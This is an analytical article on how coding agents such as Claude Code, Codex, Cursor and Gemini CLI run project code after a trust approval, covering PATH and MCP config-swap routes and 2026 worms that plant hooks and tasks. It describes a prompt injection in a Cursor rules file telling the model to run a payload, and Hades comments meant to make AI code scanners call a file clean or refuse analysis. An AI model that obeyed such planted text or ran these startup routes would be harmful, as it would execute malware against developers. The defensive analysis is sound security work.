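The settings that pre-approve MCP servers also take effect again, so a trusted project's servers can start without the approval question that Claude Code otherwise asks about each new server in an interactive terminal. That question gives the user a second chance to notice a suspicious command. A project's author can therefore still remove the second check, though no longer the first. A user can block a particular server by naming it in `disabledMcpjsonServers`, which takes priority over any approval, whichever file it is in.

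The same goes for most environment variables, which Anthropic says apply once the user trusts the folder. Check Point and NVD describe a delay in sending requests, but neither mentions a ban on setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in a project. A trusted project can therefore probably still redirect the user's prompts, code and API key to another server. The settings files that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found pointing to third-party proxies could work this way.

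A project's `deny` and `ask` permission rules apply immediately, since they can only block an action or add a question. Its `allow` rules, which let the model use a tool without asking, take effect only after the user trusts the folder. That single approval may also cover hooks, tool servers and redirected traffic. It may even cover other startup code, as Datadog Security Labs found with Git, and changes that someone commits later.

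Some settings never take effect from a repository, even after the user accepts. Besides `bypassPermissions`, these include the variables that control where Claude Code exports its usage data, except for a few values that switch the export off. This protection is stronger than a prompt because it does not depend on the user reading a warning or understanding a project's files. However, a team can't share those settings through the repository and has to rely on each member or on the organisation's managed settings. Anthropic has not extended this protection to hooks or MCP servers, which are among the main things teams want to share.

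## Codex and Claude Code: code that runs before the first prompt

Once a user trusts a project in Claude Code, the project's session-start hooks run without further approval. OpenAI's Codex is stricter because it also asks the user to review each hook. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs published tests showing that a malicious project could run code at startup in both programs without declaring a hook. The Codex test used an MCP server entry, and the Claude Code test changed which program ran when Claude Code called Git. In both tests, the project's code ran after the user trusted the folder but before the user typed anything, without needing a model response or asking the user to approve a command.

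Datadog Security Labs ran the tests with Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS. Both routes use ordinary features that teams rely on, so the researchers didn't need to exploit a bug.

### Codex's two decisions

Codex separates trust in a project from trust in its hooks. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex ignores an untrusted project's whole `.codex` folder, including its settings, hooks and rules about which commands may run. The user's own settings and hooks still load. Datadog traces part of this protection to version 0.122.0, which stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks or command rules.

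Since version 0.129.0, Codex has skipped each command hook until the user reviews and trusts its exact definition, even if the user has already trusted the project. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Users can also type `/hooks` to see where a hook came from, trust it or turn it off.

OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the exceptions to the review requirement. Hooks that an organisation deploys through managed settings need no review, and users can't turn them off from the hook menu. A command-line option also skips the review, which OpenAI intends for automated jobs whose hooks have already been checked some other way. Installing a plugin does not approve its hooks, so they still need review.

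### What a hook's hash covers

When a user approves a hook, Codex stores a hash of its definition. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. An attacker therefore can't quietly add a hook to a trusted project or rewrite an approved hook's command.

The definition often contains only a short command that runs a script stored in another file, such as `check.py` in the repository. The hash covers the command, including the script's name, but not the script's contents. If someone changed `check.py`, Codex would run the new version under the old approval. Even at the first review, a user who reads only the definition hasn't seen what the script does.

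This is the usual way to write a hook. In the main example in OpenAI's documentation, all six hooks call separate scripts, five of which are in the repository.

Hashing the script as well, or signing its full content as JACS does, would catch a change to `check.py`. But a script can load other files or download code when it runs, and a hash of the script would not cover those.

Codex keeps the approvals in the user's own Codex settings file, according to docs.rs' *sidekick 0.7.0*, the source code of a tool that protects unsaved work in the Neovim editor. A project therefore can't include approval for its own hooks, as projects once could for MCP servers in Claude Code. However, any program that can write to the user's file can add an approval. Sidekick does this for its own hooks by calculating the hash as Codex would and saving it, so the user doesn't have to review them. Malware with the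 same access could do this too.

### An MCP server that started without a hook review

A Codex project can list MCP servers in `.codex/config.toml`. An entry for a local server specifies the program to run, its arguments, its working folder and any environment variables to set. The entry can also name variables for Codex to pass on from the user's environment, so the server receives any access keys they hold.

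Datadog's test project had an entry that configured Codex to run a Python script from the repository as a server. After the user trusted the project, Codex loaded the entry and started the script. The script would run even if it offered no useful tools and the user never called one.

Codex would not have run a hook with the same command until it was reviewed, although both entries make Codex run a command from the project at startup. A server process that can write to the user's Codex settings could even use sidekick's method to approve the project's hooks.

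Even in trusted projects, Codex ignores the `notify` setting, which runs a command on the user's machine, and settings that change where Codex sends its model requests. As of May 2026, OpenAI's list of ignored settings did not include MCP servers. Adding them would have blocked the route that Datadog used, but it would also have stopped teams from sharing a server through the repository.

### A project that replaced Git

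The Claude Code test relied on `PATH`, an environment variable that lists the folders where programs are stored. When one program starts another by name alone, the computer searches these folders in order and runs the first match. A project's settings file can change this list.

Anthropic says that Claude Code begins each conversation with a Git snapshot of the repository, including the current branch and recent commits. The version that Datadog tested ran Git by name rather than by full path.

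The researchers put a script called `git` in a folder in the repository and set `PATH` so that the computer searched that folder first. When the user trusted the project, Claude Code ran the script instead of Git. The script recorded that it had run, then passed the request to the real Git, so Claude Code received Git's normal output and the session started normally.

Nizry's earlier attacks through Git ran before the user answered the trust prompt. Delaying Git until the user accepts the prompt stops these attacks but not Datadog's, which begins after that point.

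A reviewer could easily miss the change, because the settings file contains no hook and a project may have good reasons to add its own tools to `PATH`. The file named `git` is a better clue, because few projects need one.

Users can turn off the repository snapshot, but this is a weak defence because Claude Code may call Git for other purposes. Organisations have a stronger defence in setting `PATH` through Anthropic's managed settings. This should defeat the attack because a managed variable overrides the same variable in a project, but it is difficult to choose one list of folders that works on every developer's machine.

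Codex may have a similar weakness. Its `shell_environment_policy` setting can define `PATH` for programs that Codex launches, and OpenAI's list of settings that projects can't change does not include it. Datadog did not report testing this setting, so it is unclear whether it affects anything that Codex runs before the first prompt.

### Why a list of forbidden names stays incomplete

Stopping projects from setting `PATH` is not enough, because other environment variables can also lead to code execution, although some take effect later. `BASH_ENV` can make Bash run a file when it starts. `NODE_OPTIONS` and `PYTHONPATH` can change what code Node.js and Python load.

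Datadog argues that a list of forbidden variable names will always be incomplete, because any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something. The maker of a coding agent can't know every program on its users' machines, or which variables each one reads. For example, a company's internal build tool might run the command stored in a variable that nobody outside the company knows about.

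A list of permitted names would be safer, since Claude Code would reject unfamiliar variables by default, but it would break projects that depend on a variable the list left out. In 2025, OpenAI stopped Codex from automatically loading `.env` files, where projects commonly store variables, according to the release notes in *github openai/codex rust-v0.30.0*. This closed that route without anyone having to decide which names were dangerous.

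Controls on a single feature have the same problem. Organisations can restrict Claude Code or Codex to hooks that they deploy themselves. In Claude Code, this restriction also covers the commands behind the status line and file suggestions, so Anthropic has recognised that other settings can run commands too. But neither restriction would have stopped Datadog's tests, which used no hooks.

In October 2026 Anthropic added to the list by introducing mods, plugins whose code can change Claude Code's deeper behaviour. Since 9 November, mods have been able to call tools without a permission prompt, even when the user's rules would normally require one. Rules that forbid a tool still apply.

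### Changes since the tests

Both companies have tightened security in their programs since Datadog published its results. For Codex, the table below uses Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, which run to 18 November. For Claude Code, it uses Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026) and Anthropic's changelog to 10 November.

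| Date in 2026 | Program | Change | Effect on Datadog's routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Codex 0.147.0 | Blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories | None, because the test project was trusted |
| 28 August | Claude Code 2.1.251 | Stops projects from setting the variables for its configuration folder and temporary folders | None, because `PATH` is not among them |
| 29 September | Claude Code | Stops projects from setting several Windows system variables | None |
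| 9 November | Claude Code | On Windows, skips relative and network folders in `PATH` when looking for programs it starts itself | Blocks the tested form of the Git route, on Windows only |
| 13 November | Codex 0.169.0 | Keeps project settings and MCP servers off when `codex exec` runs in an untrusted folder | None, because the test project was trusted |

Anthropic's August and September changes added names to a list. The November change addressed the cause more directly by altering how Claude Code looks for programs. A relative `PATH` entry, which Datadog's test used, gives a folder's position starting from the current folder, so an attacker can write one without knowing where the user saved the project. An attacker could still try a full path but would have to guess the project's location.

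According to the changelog, this improvement applies only to Windows. Datadog ran its test on macOS, so the original attack may still work there. The improvement also covers only programs that Claude Code starts itself. A script that later runs `git` by name would still use the project's version of `PATH` to find it.

Both Codex changes affect projects that the user has not trusted. The November change matters for automation because `codex exec` runs Codex non-interactively, when nobody may be present to answer a prompt. A script that needs the project's settings must now use the `--trust` option to explicitly save the decision to trust the project. Neither change adds a review of MCP servers in trusted projects, so Datadog's Codex route probably still works.

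### Does trusting a project mean accepting its code?

The vendors treat a user's acceptance of the trust dialog as permission for the project to run code. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that they confirmed this as intended behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic did treat the MCP flaw Check Point reported as a vulnerability because, according to the advisory text in Miggo's *CVE 2025 59536*, a project could run code before the user accepted the dialog. By that standard, neither of the routes Datadog describes is a vulnerability.

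There is a good case for this view. Developers usually run a project's code when they build or test it, so hostile code would soon run anyway. A single clear decision may also protect people better than a series of prompts they learn to click through. If no list of dangerous settings can be complete, a vendor that promised to filter them all would give users false confidence.

The argument is weaker for people who open a project to find out whether it is safe. They may want an agent to read the code because they don't yet want to run it. Codex partly addresses this by letting users decline to trust a project and still work in it with the project's settings turned off. But many people won't know that this is the safer choice, and a fake recruiter or client can give them a reason to trust the project.

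Codex's hook review is also somewhat inconsistent with the vendors' position that trusting a project means accepting all its code, since users must still approve hooks separately. The review catches new and altered hooks, but someone who has just refused a suspicious one could reasonably believe that the project has run nothing, when its MCP server may already have started. OpenAI could reduce this confusion by listing every command that a project will start on the hook review screen, though the list would still miss indirect routes such as `PATH`.

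Datadog has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security monitoring and is previewing a product that detects attacks on coding agents. Its article promotes both. Its main advice, which requires neither product, is to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, even if a quick review finds nothing. It also offers search terms for finding risky settings, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project is safe.

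Datadog recommends that organisations monitoring their developers' computers watch for coding agents that start Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside a project folder, especially before the first prompt. Normal Git and MCP activity can look similar, so an alert should combine several details, such as which process started the program, when it ran and where its file is stored. In the Claude Code test, the file's location would have been the strongest clue, because the real Git is rarely stored inside the project it manages.

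## Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI: one approval for every later version

A user answers a trust prompt once, but the project's files keep changing afterwards. If the host program records only that the user agreed, it will run whatever the files contain the next time it starts. This is the check-to-use gap, known in security papers as TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). The timeline below shows how it could affect an invented project.

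| Date | What happens | What the host program does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | A developer opens a shared project whose settings list an MCP server for searching the team's notes | Asks the developer, who approves the server |
| 3 June | Someone changes the server's command in the shared repository | Nothing, because it isn't running |
| 4 June | The developer downloads the latest files and starts the agent | Finds the January approval and runs the June command |

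The gap here lasts almost five months. In many older flaws of this kind, an attacker had to swap a file in the instant between a program checking it and opening it. A saved approval removes that time pressure, so the attacker may be someone who joined the project long after its users trusted it.

### CVE-2025-54136: Cursor remembered only a name

Cursor is an AI code editor. When a user opened a project, Cursor checked the project's `.cursor` folder for MCP servers and prompted the user to approve any new ones. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that Cursor then stored only the server's name. If the command under that name later changed, Cursor ran the new command without prompting the user again.

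Researchers at Check Point first approved a server with a harmless command, then kept its name and replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the replacement every time the user opened the project, so the approved entry became a lasting backdoor.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now brought up an approval prompt. Check Point published its findings on 5 August.

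MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 (high severity) and lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* rates it 8.8. Both scores use CVSS 3.1 and differ only because the lower one assumes the attacker needs a high level of access beforehand, while the higher one assumes a low level.

The attacker needs permission to change the version of the code the user is working on, or a way to write files on the user's machine. In a company, every developer on a project may have that permission, so the 8.8 score seems more accurate for a shared repository. CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 4 August, but that was a day before Check Point published the details.

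### The same gap in three more agents

Claude Code had a similar name-only check. In *MCP Config Swap*, the penetration tester Belt found that versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 saved an approved server's name in the user's local settings file. In later sessions, Claude Code compared only the name, not the command, its arguments or its environment variables. Belt approved a server called `helper`, pointed it to a different script and restarted Claude Code. The script ran with the user's full rights, without a prompt.

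Users who had approved all of a project's servers at once were more exposed, because an attacker could also add servers with new names.

MITRE's record classifies the Cursor flaw as command injection, which usually means that a program treats data as part of a command. Belt classifies the problem as a failure to verify that data is authentic. Belt's classification fits better because both programs ran exactly the command in the file and failed only to check that the user had approved it.

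The security company Mindgard reported the wider problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026 and published its findings in May. After a user had trusted a project, someone could change the project's MCP servers, and all three companies' coding agents would run the new commands the next time they started.

In Claude Code, Mindgard changed an approved server in `.mcp.json` and found nine other routes through files in the repository. Some ran commands, others leaked data or injected prompts, and none triggered a new approval prompt.

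In Codex, the change was in `.codex/config.toml`, which can also set the sandbox mode and the policy for approving the model's commands. One commit might therefore both start a process and loosen the limits on the model. Codex asks for approval again when a hook's definition changes, so the gap mainly affects its other settings.

Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, reads its servers from `.gemini/settings.json`. Its first trust prompt lists these servers, which gives users more information than a general question about the folder. But once the user agrees, Gemini CLI loads later changes to the file without another prompt.

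Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and OpenAI as "Informational / P5". Google chose "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

### The vendors' reasons and Mindgard's replies

None of the companies disputed how its agent behaved. They disagreed with Mindgard about whether the behaviour was a security flaw.

Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder trusts the repository's contents as they change, and that teams control those changes through code review. It gave Belt a similar answer, adding that anyone who can get a change to `.mcp.json` accepted already has significant trust within the project. This is a fair point, because requiring a new approval for MCP servers wouldn't stop hostile code in the project's build scripts or tests.

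OpenAI also considered the repository already trusted. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they accept them unread. If several developer tools each asked about the same change, users could face overlapping prompts. Google treated the behaviour as a deliberate design in which trust belongs to the folder's path.

Mindgard replied that the prompts never explain this. A user who clicks yes sees the files as they are that day, but the approval also covers changes made by a contractor who joins six months later, or by a thief with a colleague's stolen access token. The criticism of the wording is justified. In July 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompt to show the top folder of the repository it covers, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.218 Major Updates* (2026). Users can now see how much of the disk they are trusting, but not that their approval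 extends to future commits.

Mindgard gives the example of a pull request that touches forty files and changes `npx` to `bash` in one of them. A reviewer could easily miss that one word, or not know that the field starts a process. A team can reduce the risk by having someone who understands these settings approve every change to them. Even then, the reviewer is often not the developer whose machine runs the command, and code review doesn't catch edits that malware makes locally.

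Mindgard also compares the agents with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs defined by files in a repository. When an outsider proposes a change, a maintainer may have to approve the job before it runs. The comparison partly supports Anthropic, because changes that a maintainer has already accepted don't need this approval.

The dispute over approval fatigue depends on how often these settings change. Mindgard says they can stay the same for months, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Cursor's experience suggests this is too optimistic. In early 2026, Swirhun complained on Cursor's forum, in a post titled *Enable MCP Notifiat*, that Cursor no longer notified users when a project's server file was edited. Cursor's staff replied that they had removed the notification because it appeared too often and disrupted people's work.

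That notification also announced new servers, so its frequency doesn't show how often approved servers changed. But Swirhun wanted it back in order to edit the file automatically and re-enable the server each time. Mindgard's estimate also leaves out prompts caused by users' own edits. A host program that compares only the content can't tell these edits from an attacker's.

Removing the notification did not reopen the gap, because Cursor left the edited server off and the new command didn't run. The user lost access to a tool and might wonder why.

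According to Classmethod, Claude Code can ask for approval when an organisation changes the settings it sends to users from a server, but since version 2.1.218 has skipped the prompt for harmless changes to features or costs. Anthropic could do the same for project files by asking for approval when a command changes but not when only the formatting does.

For entries that start a process at launch, Mindgard has the better case. A new prompt won't stop a determined insider, but it gives the developer a chance to notice the change before it runs. If harmless edits don't trigger the prompt, it should also be rare enough that people read it.

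### Tying approval to a hash of the content

Mindgard proposes a remedy in four steps:

1. When the user approves a project, the host program computes a hash of each settings file that can start something. It does the same for the files those settings refer to, such as hook scripts.
2. It stores the hashes with the approval.
3. At each start, it computes the hashes again. If one differs, or a file has appeared or disappeared, the host program pauses. It shows the old and new text and who committed the change, then asks for approval.
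4. If the user agrees, it saves the new hashes. If not, it refuses to start the affected entries.

As with Codex's hook approvals, the hashes must be stored where the repository can't change them. The committer's name is only weak evidence of who made the commit, because Git lets people put any name on it.

Suppose a user has approved this invented server:

```json
"diary-tools": {
  "command": "npx",
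  "args": ["diary-server"]
}
```

The `npx` command runs a program from an npm package, here one called `diary-server`. A later commit changes `npx` to `bash`, which runs shell scripts, and leaves the rest alone. If the server starts in the project folder, `bash` will look there for a script called `diary-server`. The same commit could add that script, and it would run instead of the package without the user ever having seen it.

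| What the host program compares | At approval | After the commit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's name | `diary-tools` | `diary-tools` | The values match, so the script runs |
| A hash of the whole entry | `HASH-A` | `HASH-B` | The values differ, so the host program asks again |

The user would then see `npx` crossed out and `bash` in its place. Someone who doesn't know the difference might still approve the change, so a good prompt would also explain that the server will now run a file from the project.

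If someone edits the accepted script, the entry's hash stays the same, as with Codex's hooks. Mindgard's first step covers this case by hashing the script too, provided the host program identifies `diary-server` as a file.

Belt suggests hashing only each server's command, arguments, environment variables, web address and connection type. This could ignore formatting changes, so it would cause fewer prompts than hashing the whole file, but it would miss an edited script.

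Neither proposal would catch a malicious new release of the package that `npx` runs, because nothing in the project changes. Specifying an exact version would help if the host program checks it, but the host program didn't in the Plugin4Shell case.

Even with a complete hash, a file could change in the short time between the comparison and the launch. The host program can prevent this by running the same copy of the file that it hashed. If it reloads settings during a session, it also has to compare them then, because a user may download new files while the agent is open.

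Codex would be the easiest to fix. According to Mindgard, it already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use that fingerprint to cancel an old approval when the configuration changes.

### VS Code's change of policy, and the position in December 2026

Mindgard cited VS Code as proof that asking for approval again was practical. In June 2026, VS Code's documentation still said users had to confirm their trust in an MCP server after adding it or changing its configuration. The one exception was that users got no prompt if they started a server directly from its configuration file.

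VS Code has since dropped this separate confirmation for servers in a project's files. Its current security guide says that these servers inherit Workspace Trust, the editor's approval for a whole folder, and can start without a prompt of their own. VS Code tells users to review the configuration, "including changes made by others", before trusting a repository. According to the *MCP configuration reference*, the command that resets trust in MCP servers now affects only those from outside the project.

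Microsoft has therefore moved towards the position that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google defended. Mindgard can no longer use VS Code as an example of its remedy for project files, though the change doesn't show that the old confirmation was ineffective.

The table shows how each product treats a changed MCP server in a project the user has already trusted. The evidence for Cursor and Gemini CLI is several months old, so either product may have changed by December.

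| Product | Treatment of a changed server | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Leaves it off until the user enables it, possibly without a notification | Swirhun's post and the staff reply, early 2026 |
| Claude Code | Probably runs the new command under the old approval | Belt's and Mindgard's tests, and Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 |
| Codex | Probably runs the new command, though a changed hook needs a new review | Mindgard's findings, May 2026, and later release notes |
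| Gemini CLI | Loads the change without a new prompt | Mindgard's findings, May 2026 |
| VS Code | Can start the server without a separate prompt | VS Code's documentation, December 2026 |

Anthropic lists Claude Code statuses for servers that are awaiting approval, rejected, disabled or blocked by an organisation, but none for an approved server whose command has changed. The August and November changes to Codex cover only untrusted projects.

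VS Code is stricter about new folders, opening them in Restricted Mode, which turns off agents and blocks tasks until the user trusts the folder. However, trusting a parent folder also covers every folder inside it, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*. Someone who trusts their main projects folder has therefore approved any repository they later download into it, before seeing even its first version.

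## Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma: worms that write agent settings

If one approval covers every later version of a project, an attacker who can change the project doesn't need its users to approve it again. In 2026 several worms, which are malware that spreads by copying itself, took advantage of this. They stole developers' access tokens and used them to add startup commands to every project the tokens could reach. The commands ran in coding agents and in the editor VS Code, where attackers had already been abusing a similar feature for months.

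### From fake job interviews to real projects

A VS Code task is a saved command, such as one that builds a project. Projects keep their tasks in `.vscode/tasks.json`, and the option `"runOn": "folderOpen"` makes the editor run a task when someone opens the folder. This works much like a session-start hook but doesn't need an agent.

Contagious Interview, the fake-recruiter campaign, had adopted these tasks by November 2025, according to OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview Malware Weaponizes Microsoft VSCode Tasks*. OpenSourceMalware, which keeps a database of malicious packages, attributes the campaign to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Trend Micro says that the recruiters present the malicious project as a technical test, and that the task runs as soon as the candidate accepts VS Code's trust prompt.

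That method needs a fake project and a persuaded victim. OpenSourceMalware's *TasksJacker DPRK Attack Compromises GitHub Users Via VS Code Tasks* describes a related campaign in which attackers put malicious tasks into repositories that GitHub users already had. A third campaign, PolinRider, hides code in the build settings of genuine projects and uses tasks that run when a folder is opened as a fallback. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* counted 675 infected repositories on 8 March 2026 and, five weeks later, 1,951 belonging to 1,047 owners. Some of this growth may come from better searching, but OpenSourceMalware believes that even the higher figure is a serious undercount.

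VS Code's developers at first defended the existing design. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026), Daniel Imms argues that the trust prompt is the protection, and that a malicious folder, once trusted, would still be dangerous with automatic tasks off. This is true because extensions can also run a trusted project's code. The team still turned automatic tasks off by default in Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026).

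Several accounts of the later worms state that opening an infected folder in VS Code was enough to run the malware. Under the new default, from version 1.109, that should be true only for people who had turned automatic tasks back on. Cursor, which is based on VS Code, may have been more exposed. Particle News reports that Cursor comes with the folder trust feature switched off and that its developer decided to keep running tasks automatically. Cursor may have adopted VS Code's safer default since then.

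### Mini Shai-Hulud, step by step

Mini Shai-Hulud, named after an earlier npm worm called Shai-Hulud, appeared on 29 April 2026 in four npm packages for SAP's business software. Security companies attribute it to a criminal group called TeamPCP, but OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* says it is unsettled whether the same people wrote both worms. A second, larger wave began on 11 May with packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries.

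The two waves differed in detail but followed the same sequence:

1. A developer or an automated build installs a compromised package, and npm runs a script during the installation. In April, this script downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to start the main payload. Security tools that watch only Node.js, the more common choice, could miss it.

2. The payload collects credentials, including GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys and SSH keys. In April it posted them, encrypted or not, where the attackers could collect them: in new public repositories on the victim's own GitHub account. In May it sent them through the network of an encrypted messaging app.

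3. Using the GitHub token, the payload adds a folder-open task for VS Code and a session-start hook for Claude Code to the victim's repositories. In April it could do this on up to fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each one.

4. Another developer downloads an infected repository and opens it. The task or hook runs the payload there, and any tokens on that machine give the worm access to more repositories.

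5. The payload also looks for npm packages that the victim maintains and publishes infected versions of them, which restarts the sequence.

Victims saw little sign of the hook running. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a version that searched more than 130 file locations for secrets without showing anything in the terminal.

Claude Code's trust prompt was a weak defence here. Fogel (2026) points out in *Your agents answer to Hades* that developers accept such prompts by reflex for their own company's repositories, where the malicious commit may have been made with a colleague's stolen token. On build servers, teams often turn these prompts off because nobody is there to answer them.

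### Why removing the package left the infection in place

Uninstalling an npm package deletes the package's own files but not a hook it has written elsewhere. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* warns that such a hook runs the payload again whenever the developer opens the affected tool.

According to Tenable, the worm also went beyond project folders and searched the user's home folder for agents' settings files. A hook in Claude Code's personal settings applies to every project, so it could keep running after the developer had deleted the infected project.

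Other copies were on GitHub, in repositories the worm had already changed. npm could withdraw a malicious package within hours, but that left these copies in place. A developer who erased a laptop and downloaded an affected project again could get the hook back.

### Valid proof of origin on malicious packages

The TanStack packages carried provenance attestations, which are signed records of the repository and automated build that produced a package. These records are meant to expose packages that an attacker has built elsewhere. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

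Such attestations are sometimes called forged, but here the signatures were genuine. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces how the attacker got malware into the real release process:

- An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job on GitHub built the proposed code without waiting for a maintainer's approval.
- That code put malicious files into a cache, a store of reusable files that the release job also used.
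- About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release job, which loaded the files from the cache.
- The malware read a short-lived publishing token from the job's memory and uploaded the packages to npm itself.

The project's tests had failed, so the release job skipped its publishing step. The packages appeared on npm anyway, with attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. Checking the attestations would have shown where the packages came from, but not whether a maintainer had meant to release them or whether the code was safe.

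Comparing a release with the project's history can also expose malicious code. In the same wave, attackers published version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python package. VentureBeat reports that the security company SafeDep found no matching release tag and no commits from that day. This check would miss malicious code that was also committed to the repository, which is how the next worm spread.

### Miasma: five launchers for one payload

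Miasma, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, began spreading through npm packages and GitHub repositories on 3 June 2026. In the npm packages, it avoided ordinary install scripts by hiding a command in `binding.gyp`, a build file that npm processes automatically. It also committed its files directly to GitHub repositories, while those projects' published npm packages stayed clean.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examined a commit to mantine-datatable, a table component that Ionut-Cristian Florescu maintains. The commit's title described a dependency update, but no dependencies changed. The commit added a 4.3-megabyte payload, `.github/setup.js`, and changed five small files so that each would run the payload. The worm made the same commit in five of Florescu's repositories within 49 seconds.

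| File | What starts the payload | Does a model have to obey? |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code starts a session | No |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI starts a session | No |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code opens the folder, if automatic tasks are on | No |
| `package.json` | Someone runs the project's tests | No |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor's model follows an instruction to run the file | Yes |

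The Cursor file was a prompt injection that described the script as necessary for the project's setup. A model could recognise the trick and refuse to run the script, but a copy of Cursor that still ran folder-open tasks would have started the payload from the VS Code file anyway.

An earlier attack, in August 2025, depended on models for part of its work. Malware in Nx, a tool for building software, used AI programs on its victims' machines to look for secrets. Miasma's hooks used the same kind of program only to start ordinary code.

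Later versions targeted more tools. Fogel describes Hades, a descendant of Miasma that searched for the files of 14 agents and related systems. It ran code directly through Claude Code and VS Code but relied on instructions to the model in Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot and Aider. Dataminr counts 15 tools in what appears to be Miasma's published source code. Fogel and Dataminr may have studied different builds, and the worm did not necessarily infect people through every tool they counted.

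Hades also included text aimed at the AI models that companies use to scan suspicious code. Fogel cites one comment meant to make the model label the file clean, and another meant to make it refuse to analyse the file. A defender who relied only on such a scanner might get a wrong result or no result.

### How many packages, repositories and victims

Published totals for these worms differ partly because they count different things.

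TanStack counted only its own packages in the May wave. Borecraft (2026) gives a total across npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python code, but notes that the number was still changing and depended on who was counting. That probably explains VentureBeat's slightly higher figure.

On 5 June, SafeDep published a list of 123 repositories that had Miasma's hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that on 11 June, 86 of them still had the payload, 21 were clean, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. A new search found more infected repositories, which brought the current total back to 123. The search must therefore have added 37, so at least 160 repositories had carried Miasma's files at some point.

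The figure of 73 Microsoft repositories is OpenSourceMalware's count of those GitHub had disabled, some of which may not have been infected. Fogel writes that the worm reached all of them. But in Security Affairs' *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories*, a Microsoft spokesperson says the company removed some repositories while it investigated, then restored some after a review.

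| Wave | What the figure counts | Total | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Shai-Hulud, April | Repositories the worm spread to | More than 1,000 | OpenSourceMalware, on the first wave |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May | TanStack packages | 42 packages, 84 versions | TanStack, 11 May |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May | All npm and PyPI packages | 169 packages, 373 versions | Borecraft, 12 May |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May | All npm and PyPI packages | 172 packages | VentureBeat, on the May wave |
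| Miasma, June | npm packages | 57 packages, at least 286 versions | SafeDep, on 3 June |
| Miasma, June | Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled | 73 | OpenSourceMalware, June |
| Miasma, June | Repositories with both hooks | 123 | SafeDep, 5 June |
| Miasma, June | Repositories still infected | 123, on 665 branches | SafeDep, 11 June |

The number of infected packages doesn't measure the number of victims. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages about 20 minutes after they appeared, and TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded them by then. The repository totals also don't measure how often a hook or task ran.

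GitHub is the largest confirmed victim among these cases. Attackers copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories after an employee's device received a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension. Windows Report's *GitHub Links Internal Repository Breach To TanStack Supply-Chain Attack* connects that extension to the TanStack compromise. The breach began with the extension rather than an agent's settings file, and the number of stolen repositories doesn't measure how far the worm spread.

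Florescu is a confirmed victim of Miasma, since GitHub's logs show that the attacker used his token. Microsoft notified a small number of customers who had downloaded content from affected repositories, but did not say how many.

### What the clean-up had to cover

Florescu replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but in June the worm used a token he had held since January for GitHub's command-line program. GitHub can issue many tokens under one authorisation, and cancelling some of them leaves the others working. Florescu would have had to revoke the whole authorisation to cancel them all.

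Revoking it too early could also cause damage. Hades installed a background service that checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked and, if it didn't, deleted the user's home folder. Fogel estimates that this service stayed active for about 72 hours. A safe clean-up therefore had to follow a particular order:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network and remove the worm's background services, including the one that watches the token.
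2. From a clean machine, revoke the whole GitHub authorisation and replace every other credential that the infected machine could reach.
3. Remove malicious hooks and tasks from the user's personal settings as well as from each project.
4. Search every branch of every repository for the payload, without opening the project in an editor or agent.
5. Reset each infected branch to the commit before the infection, then ask GitHub to delete the leftover data. An ordinary revert removes the payload from the current files but keeps it in the history.

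Many maintainers missed the fourth step. The developers of the software testing platform MeterSphere cleaned the main branch of one repository on 8 June, but three days later SafeDep found the payload on three other branches.

The payload's file name was a much better clue than a commit's author or date, though a new version of the worm could easily change it. SafeDep catalogued 808 commits that added the payload, and all but three used the real maintainer's name and email address. The worm also backdated commits, some to as early as 2013, to fit each branch's history.

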